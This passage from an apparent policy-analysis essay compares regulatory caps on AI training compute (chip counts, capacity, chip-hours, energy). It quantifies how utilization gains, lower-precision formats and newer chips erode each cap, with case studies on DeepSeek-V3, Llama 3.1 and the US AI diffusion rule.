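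A cap on computing capacity still doesn't limit how long a developer trains or what share of the peak rate it achieves. Whether the developer can get around the cap by lowering precision depends on how the rule defines the peak rate. If the rule always uses the BF16 rate, a developer can switch the same 1,000 H100s to FP8 and double the number of operations in the run. The bit-length rating that Scher and colleagues use for chips has the same effect. If the rule instead uses the rate for the format in which the developer trains, a cluster running in FP8 may contain only 500 H100s, so switching doesn't allow a larger run. Inspectors would then have to know the format throughout the run.

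A proposal that doesn't specify a number format can be hard to interpret. Aguirre (2025), in *How to not build AGI*, equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s or about 100 B200s. The H100 figure matches that chip's BF16 rate. The B200 figure implies 10^16 FLOP/s per chip, which is close to its rate in the 4-bit format FP4. In BF16, 10^18 FLOP/s is about 440 B200s, so the same limit allows more than four times as many B200s if it is read in BF16 rather than FP4.

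A capacity cap excludes gains from faster chips only as long as those chips don't also support new, shorter number formats. The H100 has no circuits for FP4, whereas a B200 can do about 9,000 trillion FP4 operations per second. Under a capacity cap fixed in BF16, the 440 permitted B200s could in theory do 1.2 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, if FP4 proved accurate enough for the whole run and utilization stayed at 40%.

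Manufacturers can also design chips whose capacity is easier to use fully. NVIDIA built the H20 to comply with American limits on the chips it could sell to China. Its BF16 peak is about 148 trillion FLOP/s, less than a sixth of the H100's, but it fetches data from memory slightly faster. On work limited by memory speed, a cluster of H20s would use a much larger share of its permitted capacity than a cluster of H100s. A rule could also cover memory speed and the speed of the network between chips, but Al Ramiah and colleagues consider such measures too complex and variable to serve as a clear trigger, and would keep them for secondary checks.

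### Chip-hours

A cap on chip-hours limits the number of chips multiplied by the length of the run (N × L). The base case uses 1,000 H100s for 90 days, or 2.16 million H100-hours. Under a cap of that size, the developer could instead use 10,000 H100s for 9 days or 100 for two and a half years. If utilization is the same, all three runs perform the same number of operations, so the developer can't get a larger run by training for longer, as it could under a cap on the number of chips.

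A cap on chip-hours doesn't limit the chips' peak rate or utilization. In the base case, 2.16 million H100-hours yield 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The same hours yield 4.6 × 10^24 at 60% utilization, or 6.2 × 10^24 in FP8 at 40%. Using FP8 at 60% utilization yields 9.2 × 10^24, three times the base case, with no additional chips or chip-hours.

The H100's hardware limits how much software can erode the cap. The chip has no format faster than FP8 for floating-point training, and utilization can't exceed 100% unless the software skips operations, for instance by Strassen's method. At full utilization in FP8, which no real run reaches, 2.16 million H100-hours would yield 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the base case.

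The definition of a chip-hour also matters. If the rule counts every hour for which a developer reserves a chip, time lost to crashes and restarts uses up the allowance, so any improvement in reliability allows a larger run. If the rule counts only the hours in which chips are working on the run, that lost time doesn't use up the allowance, so better reliability adds less. Neither rule measures how long chips wait for data within a working hour.

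The cap in the example applies only to H100-hours. If it applied to hours on any AI chip, developers could also get more computation by switching to newer hardware. For example, 2.16 million B200-hours at 40% utilization in BF16 would yield 7.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

### Capacity multiplied by time

The tightest of the four caps limits N × H × L. Its natural unit is the H100-equivalent-hour, the capacity of one H100 for one hour, with other chips counted in proportion to their peak rates. If the rule compares chips in BF16, each hour on a B200 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalent-hours. A cap of 2.16 million H100-equivalent-hours therefore allows about 950,000 B200-hours, so upgrading to B200s doesn't increase the total capacity the developer can use.

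The only systems efficiency gains that can still erode a cap on H100-equivalent-hours are higher utilization and, if the rule fixes the peak rate in one number format, lower precision. The cap in effect limits the number of operations the chips could do at their peak rate. In BF16, 2.16 million H100-equivalent-hours is 7.7 × 10^24 potential operations, and the base case does 40% of them.

The table compares the four caps, each set so that it just allows the base case. Each of the last four columns shows the largest run permitted after one change to that case, in units of 10^24 FLOP. In the base case, the largest permitted run is 3.1 under every cap. The caps on chips and on capacity have no time limit, so their figures assume 90 days of training, except in the last column. Both caps that involve capacity use BF16 peak rates.

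| Cap | Factors left free | 60% utilization | FP8 | B200s in BF16 | 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 AI chips | Time, peak rate, utilization | 4.6 | 6.2 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 9.9 × 10^17 FLOP/s | Time, utilization, precision | 4.6 | 6.2 | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| 2.16 million AI chip-hours | Peak rate, utilization | 4.6 | 6.2 | 7.0 | 3.1 |
| 2.16 million H100-equivalent-hours | Utilization, precision | 4.6 | 6.2 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

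### Erosion by software and erosion by better chips

The utilization and FP8 columns do not change from row to row. A government that replaced a chip count with a cap on H100-equivalent-hours would stop developers from using longer runs or faster chips to get more training under the cap, but not from using better kernels. It could deal with FP8 by counting each run at the peak rate of the format it uses. That would bring the FP8 figures for the two capacity-based caps back to 3.1, but utilization gains would still not count against the cap.

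Regulators can track better chips more easily than better software. New chips have to be made, paid for, shipped and installed, so an inspector has several chances to count them. Better software can spread to every installed chip within days, and a developer could use it to enlarge its permitted run by half without anything arriving at the data centre. But gains in utilization are limited, because a cluster at 40% can improve by a factor of 2.5 at most. Chips' peak rates have no such ceiling, so over many years new hardware could erode a cap that simply counts chips much further than better kernels could.

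Because utilization has a ceiling, a regulator can allow for software improvements in advance by setting the cap as if every chip ran at full utilization in its fastest format. To keep every run on H100s below 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP, it would allow 432,000 H100-hours instead of 2.16 million. No improvement in kernels could then take a run over the intended size. However, the cap would start out very strict. A developer at 40% utilization in BF16 could do only 6.2 × 10^23 FLOP, a fifth of the intended limit, and the developers with the weakest software would lose the most.

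### Why limit speed as well as total operations

Proposals that limit computing speed also cap total operations. *A Narrow Path* is the clearest example. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it sets prohibitions at 10^27 FLOP and 10^19 FLOP/s, and licensing thresholds at 10^25 FLOP and 10^17 FLOP/s.

The speed limit may be there to give inspectors more time to notice a breach of the operation cap. In each pair of limits, the total is 10^8 times the speed, so a cluster at the speed limit would need 10^8 seconds, or about 3.2 years, to reach the forbidden total at full utilization, and almost eight years at 40%. If there were only an operation cap, a developer with a very large cluster could exceed it in days, perhaps before any inspector noticed. Under both limits, the developer would have to keep training for years or build a larger cluster, which is a separate offence and easier to see.

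Arms controllers call this kind of margin breakout time, meaning the time a country would need to make enough material for a nuclear bomb once it decided to. The essay *AI Breakout Time* argues for setting AI thresholds the same way, so that even a skilled and well-funded team would need at least a certain time to get from permitted capabilities to gravely dangerous ones. It also proposes letting regulators adjust the threshold, downward if necessary, as that time shrinks.

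Systems efficiency shortens the breakout time, even though the operation cap does not change. For a cluster at the limit of 10^19 FLOP/s, raising utilization from 40% to 60% cuts the time to 10^27 FLOP from 7.9 years to 5.3. If the limit uses BF16 rates and the developer trains in FP8, the time falls further, to 2.6 years. That still leaves plenty of time for inspections. The erosion would matter more under a pair of limits with an initial margin of only a few months.

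A speed limit also applies to hardware that inspectors can look for before training starts. A cluster at 10^19 FLOP/s, or about 10,000 H100s, draws roughly 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellite detection to stop working below about this size. They cite an automated classifier that recognized every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Facilities of 10,000 H100s have conspicuous cooling equipment, while a cluster of 100 fits in a shipping container.

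Better chips make this harder over time. A capacity cap stops them from enlarging the run, but they fit the permitted capacity into less space. About 4,400 B200s are enough for 10^19 FLOP/s, and they need less power than 10,000 H100s. Developers could also link several data centres that are each below the limit. Fenwick cites DiPaCo, a Google method for training one model on scattered hardware, as an example of work that could let developers avoid thresholds for single clusters. To prevent this, a capacity cap has to cover all the chips used in a run, wherever they are.

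Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s has a different purpose, since it applies to inference, the running of a finished model. He argues that this limit and his cap of 10^27 FLOP on the computation behind any output could together probably prevent a runaway to superintelligence. *Close the Gates* (2023), an earlier version of his essay, combined a limit on training with a limit on how fast a network runs.

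A cap on training restricts how capable one model can become. It does not limit how many copies of the model run at once, how fast they work or whether they work together, and a large group of fast copies might do things that a single copy could not. A model that uses a trillion weights for each token needs about 2 × 10^12 operations to produce one, so even Aguirre's limit of 10^20 operations per second would allow a million copies to run at once, each writing 50 tokens a second.

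Unlike an ordinary capacity cap, the limit also depends on utilization. The *Appendixes* to Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human* define the rate as the computation used to produce the next output, divided by the time between outputs. This counts operations actually done, so it equals N × H × U. A faster kernel raises the rate and uses up more of the allowance, so it can't increase the computation the rule permits. An operator could use about 250,000 H100s for one system at 40% utilization, but only about 100,000 at full utilization.

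The same appendixes suggest using the cluster's total speed as an approximation. If regulators read this as the peak rate, they would allow 100,000 H100s at any utilization, and better software would once again let the operator do more within the limit. A regulator who wants to prevent gains from better kernels therefore has to measure the computation the chips actually perform, which requires more access than counting them.

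Aguirre expects the limits to become harder to maintain. As chips get faster, smaller and smaller clusters will be able to reach a fixed FLOP/s limit, and eventually perhaps single chips will too. He cites a study in which the cost of a given level of computing performance fell by about 30% a year. At that rate, a cluster at the limit would cost about a sixth as much after five years, and many more organizations could afford one, some perhaps using ordinary consumer hardware.

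### Country allocations in the US diffusion rule

The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, issued in January 2025, sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could obtain advanced AI chips largely without limits, while exports to countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, remained blocked. All other countries were in the middle tier. Some countries had already needed licences for such chips, but the new rule classified every country, as the policy researcher Lennart Heim explained in ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*.

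Each country in the middle tier received an allocation of 790 million units of "total processing performance" for 2025 through 2027. The unit is again a chip's speed multiplied by bit length, so the allocation equaled about 50,000 H100s. A country that signed a security agreement with the United States could double its allocation. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer did not count toward the allocation. Companies that met American security standards could apply for separate allowances, which rose to about 320,000 H100s by 2027. The largest cloud providers faced limits on how much of their computing they could place abroad.

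The rule was meant to keep the training of the most advanced models in the United States and allied countries, and to stop chips from reaching China through third countries. A capacity limit suited both aims because an export agency can add up the capacity of the chips in each shipment but cannot see the training runs a buyer later carries out in another country. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* judged that the licensing system would make illicit re-exports much more difficult, and that the rule would give Google, Microsoft and Amazon a significant advantage over foreign providers.

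Critics objected that the rule would harm countries that were not suspected of anything. CSIS noted that Malaysia had been on track to become the world's third-largest data centre country by 2026, and that India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had also based their AI plans on getting more chips. Two days before companies would have had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would abandon the rule.

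As a limit on training, the allocation would have been loose. It did not restrict training time, utilization or precision, and a country could have put all its chips into one cluster. In 90 days, 50,000 H100s would do 1.5 × 10^26 operations at 40% utilization in BF16, or 4.6 × 10^26 at 60% in FP8. The same rule restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, yet a middle-tier country could have used its basic allocation to train its own model with that many operations in about two months.

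## How much more work engineers have drawn from each chip

Developers can still raise utilization and lower precision under a cap on chip-hours, so the cap erodes as fast as engineers make these improvements. Published utilization figures for large runs since 2020 range from about 20% to 55%. They have not risen steadily, because faster chips and sparser models offset part of the gains from better software. Lower precision offers larger gains, since NVIDIA's GB300 chips multiply 4-bit numbers up to six times as fast as 16-bit ones. In 2026, NVIDIA reported training a 550-billion-weight model with a 4-bit format.

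### What a utilization figure counts

Most developers report model FLOPs utilization, or MFU. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, define it as:

MFU = (tokens per second × operations per token) / peak rate

The operations are nominal, usually six per weight for each token plus a term for attention. If each H100 in a cluster processes 1,000 tokens a second for a model with 70 billion weights, it does 420 trillion nominal operations a second, an MFU of 42% measured against the BF16 peak.

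The monitoring software that comes with the chips reports "GPU utilization", which is different from MFU. It measures the share of time in which a chip is running any kernel, even one that mostly waits for data. Enskat and Wiesner tested six kinds of GPU in almost 3,000 short training runs. With large batches of text, NVIDIA chips showed GPU utilization near 90%, while MFU was between 28% and 44%. An AMD chip showed 100% GPU utilization whatever the batch size. A developer who entered GPU utilization in the European Commission's hardware formula could report two or three times as many operations as it actually used.

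MFU figures also follow different conventions:

- **Recomputation.** *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes an 8-billion-weight model that engineers trained on 256 GB200 chips. Its reported utilization rose from 26% to 33% when they counted the repeated forward pass, which brought it close to the 34% that measurements on the hardware gave.
- **Attention.** *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) counts the whole table of attention scores, including the masked half. For its 8-billion-weight model and 8,192-token passages, leaving out the masked half would lower every utilization figure by about 11%.
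- **Peak rate.** The same paper divides by a BF16 peak of 2,500 trillion FLOP/s for chips in NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks. Another developer with such racks divides by 2,250 trillion, which makes the same speed look 11% better.

A gap of a few percentage points between two companies' figures may therefore reflect only their bookkeeping.

### Utilization in large runs

In its 2022 paper on PaLM, Google estimated that OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had used about 21% of its chips' peak speed in training. Google reported 46% for PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, on 6,144 of its own TPU v4 chips. Counting recomputed work would raise PaLM's figure to 58%. In 2024 ByteDance reported 55% for its MegaScale training software, with a 175-billion-weight model on 12,288 NVIDIA GPUs.

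Meta reported chip utilization of 43% for Llama 3.1 405B on 8,192 H100s and 41% on 16,384. The larger cluster did slightly worse because Meta kept the batch the same size, which left each group of chips with less work between exchanges of data. Utilization fell to 38% on passages of 131,072 tokens.

The most complete public account of a recent run is the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion weights, of which 23.4 billion are active for each token. Reflection trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens with 6,144 GB300s, mostly in BF16. Utilization was 21% when the run was going smoothly but averaged 18%, because speed recovered only gradually after each restart.

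Neither figure includes the time when the run was down. Only 77% of the 21.9 days went into training steps that Reflection kept. Multiplying that by 18% gives about 14% of the peak for the whole period. Dividing the model's nominal operations by all the chip-seconds gives about 13%.

| Run | Chips | Utilization | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | NVIDIA V100s | 21% | Google's later estimate |
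| PaLM (2022) | 6,144 TPU v4s | 46% | BF16 peak, no recomputation |
| MegaScale (2024) | 12,288 NVIDIA GPUs | 55% | 175-billion-weight dense model |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Up to 16,384 H100s | 38–43% | BF16 peak, while running |
| Beam (2026) | 6,144 GB300s | 21% steady, 18% average | BF16 peak, attention left out |

Between GPT-3 and MegaScale, utilization rose by a factor of 2.6, and a cap on 16-bit capacity multiplied by time would have eroded by the same factor. Beam's utilization is back at GPT-3's level. One run doesn't establish a trend, and the companies with the strongest models do not appear to publish comparable figures, but there are good reasons for utilization to fall. Sparse models do little arithmetic for the amount of data they move. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that, in NVIDIA's measurements, matrix multiplication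 took about 70% of the running time for Llama 3 405B and under 50% for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model. Newer chips make the imbalance worse, because their multipliers have sped up more than the parts that supply them with data.

Comparing runs on different chips mixes these effects together, so a cleaner test holds the chips and the model fixed and changes only the software. In such a test, ByteDance compared MegaScale with Megatron-LM, the NVIDIA software that many developers used, and utilization rose from 41% to 55%. That gain would have eroded a cap on chip-hours by a factor of 1.34.

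Newer chips trained DeepSeek-V3 faster in NVIDIA's benchmarks, where an H100 delivered 368 trillion operations per second, a GB200 1,048 trillion and a GB300 1,233 trillion. The GB200 was 2.8 times as fast as the H100, and its higher BF16 peak accounts for a factor of 2.3 to 2.5, depending on whose peak figures one uses. Moving from the H100 to the GB200 would have eroded a cap on the number of chips by the full factor of 2.8, but a cap on BF16 capacity by only 1.1 to 1.3. The benchmarks measure speed without the crashes and restarts of a real training run.

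### Faster attention kernels

The FlashAttention series shows how much speed kernel work can add and how often engineers have to redo it. The original 2022 program ran two to three times as fast as the standard PyTorch version, according to the survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026). FlashAttention-2 divided long passages among more of the chip's processors and roughly doubled the speed again, reaching up to 73% of the peak speed of the A100, NVIDIA's main AI chip at the time.

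On the H100, the same program reached only about 35%, because it made little use of the chip's ability to fetch data and multiply at the same time. FlashAttention-3 brought this back up to 75% and added an FP8 mode, but it does not run on the H100's successor, the B200. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) reached 71% of the B200's BF16 peak, or 1,613 trillion operations per second.

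On the B200, exponentials became a bottleneck for attention alongside multiplication. Attention passes every score through an exponential function to turn the scores into weights for averaging. Each of the B200's processors can do 8,192 matrix operations per clock cycle, twice as many as the H100's, but still only 16 exponentials. For a block of 128 × 128 scores, the multiplications and the exponentials each take 1,024 cycles, so a program that did them one after the other would leave the multipliers idle half the time.

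FlashAttention-4 works on two blocks at once, so that one block's multiplications overlap with the other's exponentials. It also calculates 10–25% of the exponentials with a polynomial on the chip's general arithmetic units, and skips a rescaling step when the running maximum has barely changed. In the backward pass, the bottleneck is on-chip memory, which takes 3,328 cycles per block, compared with 2,560 for the multiplications. Zadouri and colleagues cut the memory time to 2,688 cycles by having two processors share the loading of a matrix.

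FlashAttention-4 was 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast as cuDNN, NVIDIA's library, in the forward pass. NVIDIA has since adopted many of its techniques, and newer versions of cuDNN perform about as well. Later gains on the same chip have been smaller. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) reports an average speedup of 7.3% over FlashAttention-4 across 24 test cases, but a 1.5% slowdown on the forward pass with masking, which language models use. A program that already reaches 71% of the chip's peak speed in BF16 can get at most 41% faster in that format. Larger gains require formats with fewer bits per number, and *FLAMIA* (2026) offers attention kernels for training in 8-bit and 4-bit formats.

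A faster kernel speeds up only its own part of the run. If attention takes 20% of the time, making it 2.5 times as fast speeds up the whole run by 14%, and making it 7.3% faster speeds up the run by 1.4%. Attention's share grows with the length of the passages, so kernels like these help most in long-context training.

Developing faster kernels takes few training operations. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and found that nine took a negligible number of operations to develop. A faster program for the same calculation gives the same answer, so engineers can check it without training a large model, though testing at scale can take many chips.

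### Less waiting for the network and after crashes

In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts are on different chips, so each token's data has to travel to its experts and back in every layer with experts. NVIDIA found that this traffic can take up to 60% of training time without optimization. At 60%, overlapping the traffic with arithmetic so that chips never wait for it would make training 2.5 times as fast.

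DeepSeek came close to eliminating the time its chips spent waiting for data. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the ratio of computing to communication at about one to one, so without overlap the chips would have spent about half their time waiting. DeepSeek overlapped the two with DualPipe, an improvement on ordinary pipeline parallelism, in which each group of chips holds a few consecutive layers and passes its results to the next group. DualPipe pairs the forward pass of one small batch with the backward pass of another, so the network carries one batch's data while the chips compute on the other.

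DualPipe also shortens the idle periods at the start and end of each step, when the pipeline is filling or draining, by feeding in batches from both ends. Suppose that, at each stage, a forward pass takes one unit of time, a backward pass takes two, and the two passes take three when paired. Suppose also that half of the backward pass is spent computing the adjustments to the weights. With DeepSeek's 16 stages, the report's formulas then give 45 units of idle time for the ordinary method and 14 for DualPipe. DualPipe requires keeping a second copy of the model's weights in memory.

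Even a program for a minor step can prevent a chip from computing and communicating at the same time. Reflection found that the program for normalization, which keeps numbers in a convenient range, occupied so many of a chip's processors that the communication programs could not run alongside it. Replacing the normalization program cut the time per training step by 10%.

Gains from better reliability can be even larger. Beam's training run stopped and recovered 103 times. A typical restart took about an hour, including the time to return to nearly full speed. For the last fifth of the run, Reflection introduced fixes such as better detection of failing hardware and a different schedule for saving progress. The share of time spent on useful steps rose from 73% to 92%, so the same reserved chip-hours yielded 26% more training. The 92% figure covers only 3.4 days, but the gain is comparable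 to ByteDance's from better software.

### Training in 8-bit and 4-bit numbers

A 4-bit floating-point number can take only 15 values: zero, and plus or minus 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. To train with so few values, software divides the numbers into small groups and stores a scale factor for each group, chosen so that the largest number in the group scales to about 6. In NVIDIA's NVFP4 format, each group of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor, and a second factor applies to the whole matrix.

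Four bits are still too coarse for some parts of a network. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports that training failed when NVIDIA's engineers used 4 bits in every linear layer, the matrix multiplications that make up most of a network. They kept attention, the master copy of the weights and about 15% of the linear layers, mostly at the end of the network, in a longer format. They also rounded some numbers up or down at random, with a probability proportional to how close each neighbouring value was, so that the errors would average out. With these measures they trained a 12-billion-weight model on 10 trillion tokens and compared it with the same model trained in FP8.

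| Experiment | Model and data | Baseline | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's FP8 tests | 16 and 230 billion weights, about 1 trillion tokens | BF16 | Under 0.25% |
| NVIDIA's NVFP4 study | 12 billion weights, 10 trillion tokens | FP8 | Under 1%, then just over 1.5% |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion weights, 20 trillion tokens | Branches continued in BF16 | Under 0.4% |

The gap in loss in NVIDIA's study widened near the end of training, when the adjustments are finest. Scores on most tests were nearly the same, such as 62.58% against 62.62% on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam. Coding scores differed more, at 56.7% against 59.5%, but NVIDIA suspected this was noise. Switching to BF16 for the last phase closed part of the gap in loss. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) also narrowed it, from 0.94% with NVIDIA's recipe to 0.59%, in tests on models of up to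 7 billion weights.

NVIDIA has since used the format for its own products. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model with 120 billion weights, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) one with 550 billion, 55 billion of them active. By the formula 6 · P · D, the larger run took 6.6 × 10^24 operations, so 4-bit training now works at more than six times the limit of 10^24 in MIRI's draft treaty. NVIDIA did not train a model of that size entirely in BF16 for comparison. Instead, at three points it copied the model, switched the copy to BF16 and trained it for another 74 billion tokens. On average, the copies' loss was less than 0.4% lower than that of the 4-bit model. This is good evidence that the format did little damage, but a model trained in BF16 from the start might have ended up further ahead.

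A 2020 OpenAI study of scaling found that loss falls roughly with the 0.05th power of training operations. By that rule, offsetting a 0.4% increase in loss takes about 8% more operations, and offsetting a 1.5% increase takes about 35% more. Later formulas, which include a floor below which loss cannot fall, would give higher figures. Erosion is measured only in operations, so the higher loss doesn't reduce it, but it does make the extra operations less valuable to the developer.

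The gain in speed is also smaller than the gain in peak rates. Lower precision mainly speeds up matrix multiplication. If that takes 70% of the time, as NVIDIA found for Llama 3 405B, doubling its speed makes the whole run 1.5 times as fast, and quadrupling it makes the run 2.1 times as fast. At DeepSeek-V3's share of 50%, the factors are 1.3 and 1.6. Shorter numbers also add to the gain by cutting memory and network traffic, while layers kept in 16 bits reduce it. The base case's doubling of the permitted run with FP8 is therefore close to an upper limit.

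### The ceilings

Some papers report utilization above 100%, but only because they measure 4-bit work against the chip's peak 16-bit throughput, as *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* explains. If a run is at 40% of the peak for the format it uses, better utilization can speed it up by at most a factor of 2.5.

The limit on gains from lower precision depends on the chip. The table shows peak rates relative to BF16 and the most that a run at 40% utilization in BF16 could gain from software alone.

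| Chip | FP8 | FP4 | Greatest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2× | Not supported | 5× |
| GB200 | 2× | 4× | 10× |
| GB300 | 2× | 6× | 15× |

No real run will get near the last column, which assumes that every operation uses the shortest format and no multiplier is ever idle. Even FlashAttention-4, a single kernel that specialists tuned for one chip, reaches only 71% of the peak. If a developer raised utilization from 40% to MegaScale's 55% and gained another factor of 1.6 to 2.1 from FP4, the run would grow by a factor of two to three. This is a rough guess, because faster multipliers make high utilization harder to reach.

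Number formats also have few bits left to cut. Halving FP4 would leave two bits, enough for four different values, and halving again would leave one. None of these chips multiplies one-bit or two-bit numbers faster than FP4 numbers. Manufacturers can still speed up a format by giving it more circuits. NVIDIA did this for FP4 in the GB300, so FP4 runs there at three times the rate of FP8 rather than twice.

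New chips can also restore room for software gains that earlier work had used up. Beam trained in BF16 on GB300s at 21% utilization, so its steady training speed was about a twenty-ninth of the chips' FP4 peak. A regulator who capped BF16 capacity when the best runs reached 55% utilization on chips without FP4 would have expected better kernels to less than double training speed. After developers moved to GB300s, software could have raised training speed far more under the same cap.

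### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1

DeepSeek trained its V3 model in about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, the version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for China. Meta needed about 31 million H100-hours, eleven times as many, for Llama 3.1 405B. In DeepSeek's tests, V3 outperformed every other open model. Dividing each model's nominal operations by its chip-seconds shows whether DeepSeek's engineers saved chip-hours by getting more work from each chip.

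| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Active weights per token | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| Operations, by 6 · P · D | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Chip-hours | 2.664 million | 30.84 million |
| Operations per second per chip | 343 trillion | 341 trillion |

The chips worked at nearly the same speed. DeepSeek used 11.6 times fewer chip-hours because training its model took 11.5 times fewer operations. Most of the reduction in operations comes from sparsity, since each token passes through 37 billion weights instead of 405 billion. The rest comes from training on slightly less data.

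The table uses the 2.664 million chip-hours DeepSeek spent training on the 14.8 trillion tokens. It excludes 119,000 hours for adapting the model to longer passages and 5,000 for post-training, which bring the full total to 2.788 million. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the H800 differs from the H100 in its slower links and in 64-bit arithmetic, which AI training does not use, so the two chips are comparable.

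The formula leaves out attention, which matters more for a model with few active weights. Zhao and colleagues, who work at DeepSeek, count 250 billion operations per token for V3 and 2,448 billion for Llama, assuming passages of 4,096 tokens. Those counts raise V3's speed to 386 trillion operations per second and Llama's to 344 trillion, a 12% advantage for DeepSeek. The advantage shrinks to about 5% with Erben and colleagues' detailed count for Llama. Neither of DeepSeek's figures clearly includes a small extra module, trained with V3 to predict one more token ahead, which might add a few percent.

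Time lost to crashes may have the opposite effect. DeepSeek reports using 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, which for 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly its total of 2.664 million. The company may therefore have calculated the total from the steady speed, leaving out interruptions. Meta's total probably includes them, because Meta measured about 400 trillion operations per second on 16,384 chips while training was running. Compared with that speed, DeepSeek's chips were slightly slower. Whichever count is right, the difference in speed is small compared with a tenfold difference in operations.

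Almost none of the saving, then, would have eroded a cap on chip-hours. Under such a cap, DeepSeek's methods would have allowed roughly the same number of operations as Meta's. The cap would not have restrained algorithmic efficiency, but neither would a cap on operations. A limit of either 10^25 FLOP or 10 million chip-hours would have forbidden Llama 3.1 405B and permitted DeepSeek-V3.

DeepSeek's engineers still had to work hard to reach an ordinary speed. They ran most matrix multiplications in FP8, so their 343 trillion operations per second per chip is 17% of the FP8 peak. Meta's 341 trillion is 35% of the BF16 peak. Sparse models are harder to run efficiently, and the H800's links between chips in the same server carry 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for the H100.

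Zhao and colleagues describe how they made up for this. They avoided tensor parallelism, which splits single matrix multiplications among chips and depends on those links. They gave each eight-chip server eight fast network cards and designed the model so that each token's experts are on at most four servers. A token's data crosses the network once for each of those servers, and the internal links then carry it to the chips that need it. The software sends data to the experts in FP8, which halves that traffic, and reserves up to 20 of each chip's 132 processors for communication.

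If DeepSeek had not overlapped computing with communication, its chips would have run at about half the speed. Training V3 would then have taken more than five million chip-hours, and the saving over Llama would have been closer to sixfold than elevenfold.

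## Caps on energy and on spending

A budget cap limits the electricity or money a developer may use for training. As under a cap on chip-hours, the developer can fit a larger training run under the cap by raising utilization or lowering precision. But a chip's power draw depends on its workload, and its price depends on the market, so the same software improvement can have a different effect depending on whether the cap is set in chip-hours, energy or money.

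### Power and energy

Power, in watts or megawatts, is the rate at which equipment uses energy. Energy, in joules or megawatt-hours, is power multiplied by time. Suppose the base case's 1,000 H100s draw 600 watts each, below the chip's limit of 700. Together they draw 0.6 megawatts and use 1,296 megawatt-hours in 90 days, not counting the rest of the building.

A power cap of 0.6 megawatts would limit how many of these chips could run at once but not for how long. Like a cap on the number of chips, it sets no maximum size for a run. An energy cap of 1,296 megawatt-hours does set one, since a developer who trains for longer can power fewer chips, as under a chip-hour cap. The largest run under an energy cap is

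C = E × (H × U / P)

where E is the permitted energy in joules and P is the average draw of one chip in watts. The fraction in brackets is the number of operations per joule. In the base case it is about 6.6 × 10^11, and 1,296 megawatt-hours is 4.7 × 10^12 joules, which gives 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP again.

### Busier chips draw more power

Under a chip-hour cap, raising utilization from 40% to 60% allows a training run to use 50% more computation. Under an energy cap the gain is usually smaller, because chips draw more power at higher utilization. The gain comes only from the fixed part of a chip's power draw, which higher utilization spreads over more operations.

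The single-GPU tests by Enskat and Wiesner indicate roughly how large the fixed part is. When arithmetic was the bottleneck, power rose roughly linearly with utilization, by 4.49 watts per percentage point on an A100. The table shows average utilization and power for four of their six GPUs, with the smallest and largest batches of text. The last column shows how much operations per joule increase when utilization rises by half to reach the higher utilization in the table, assuming a straight line between the two measured points.

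| GPU | Smallest batch | Largest batch | Gain in operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 0.4%, 189 W | 28.1%, 307 W | 31% |
| NVIDIA L40 | 0.4%, 200 W | 31.8%, 315 W | 32% |
| NVIDIA L4 | 0.5%, 63 W | 22.3%, 70 W | 45% |
| AMD MI210 | 1.2%, 72 W | 44.3%, 148 W | 24% |

Under a chip-hour cap, every gain in the last column would be 50%. The L4's gain is closest to 50% because its power draw hardly changes with the workload.

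The true gains may be smaller than those in the table. With the smallest batches, a chip is mostly fetching data, which also takes power. Enskat and Wiesner found that a single fitted line underestimates the power draw of data-centre GPUs in that state by 70 to 120 watts. The truly fixed part of the draw would then be smaller, leaving less to spread over the extra operations. The averages also combine three number formats. The tests did not include H100s or clusters, where chips also use power to communicate.

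If the H100 behaves roughly like the A100, it might draw 600 watts at 40% utilization and 700 at 60%. The base case's 1,296 megawatt-hours would then last 77 days at 60% utilization, and the permitted run would grow by 29% to 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with 50% growth under a chip-hour cap. The energy cap loses this advantage when a chip is already at its power limit, because if better software still raises the chip's utilization, operations per joule rise in the same proportion.

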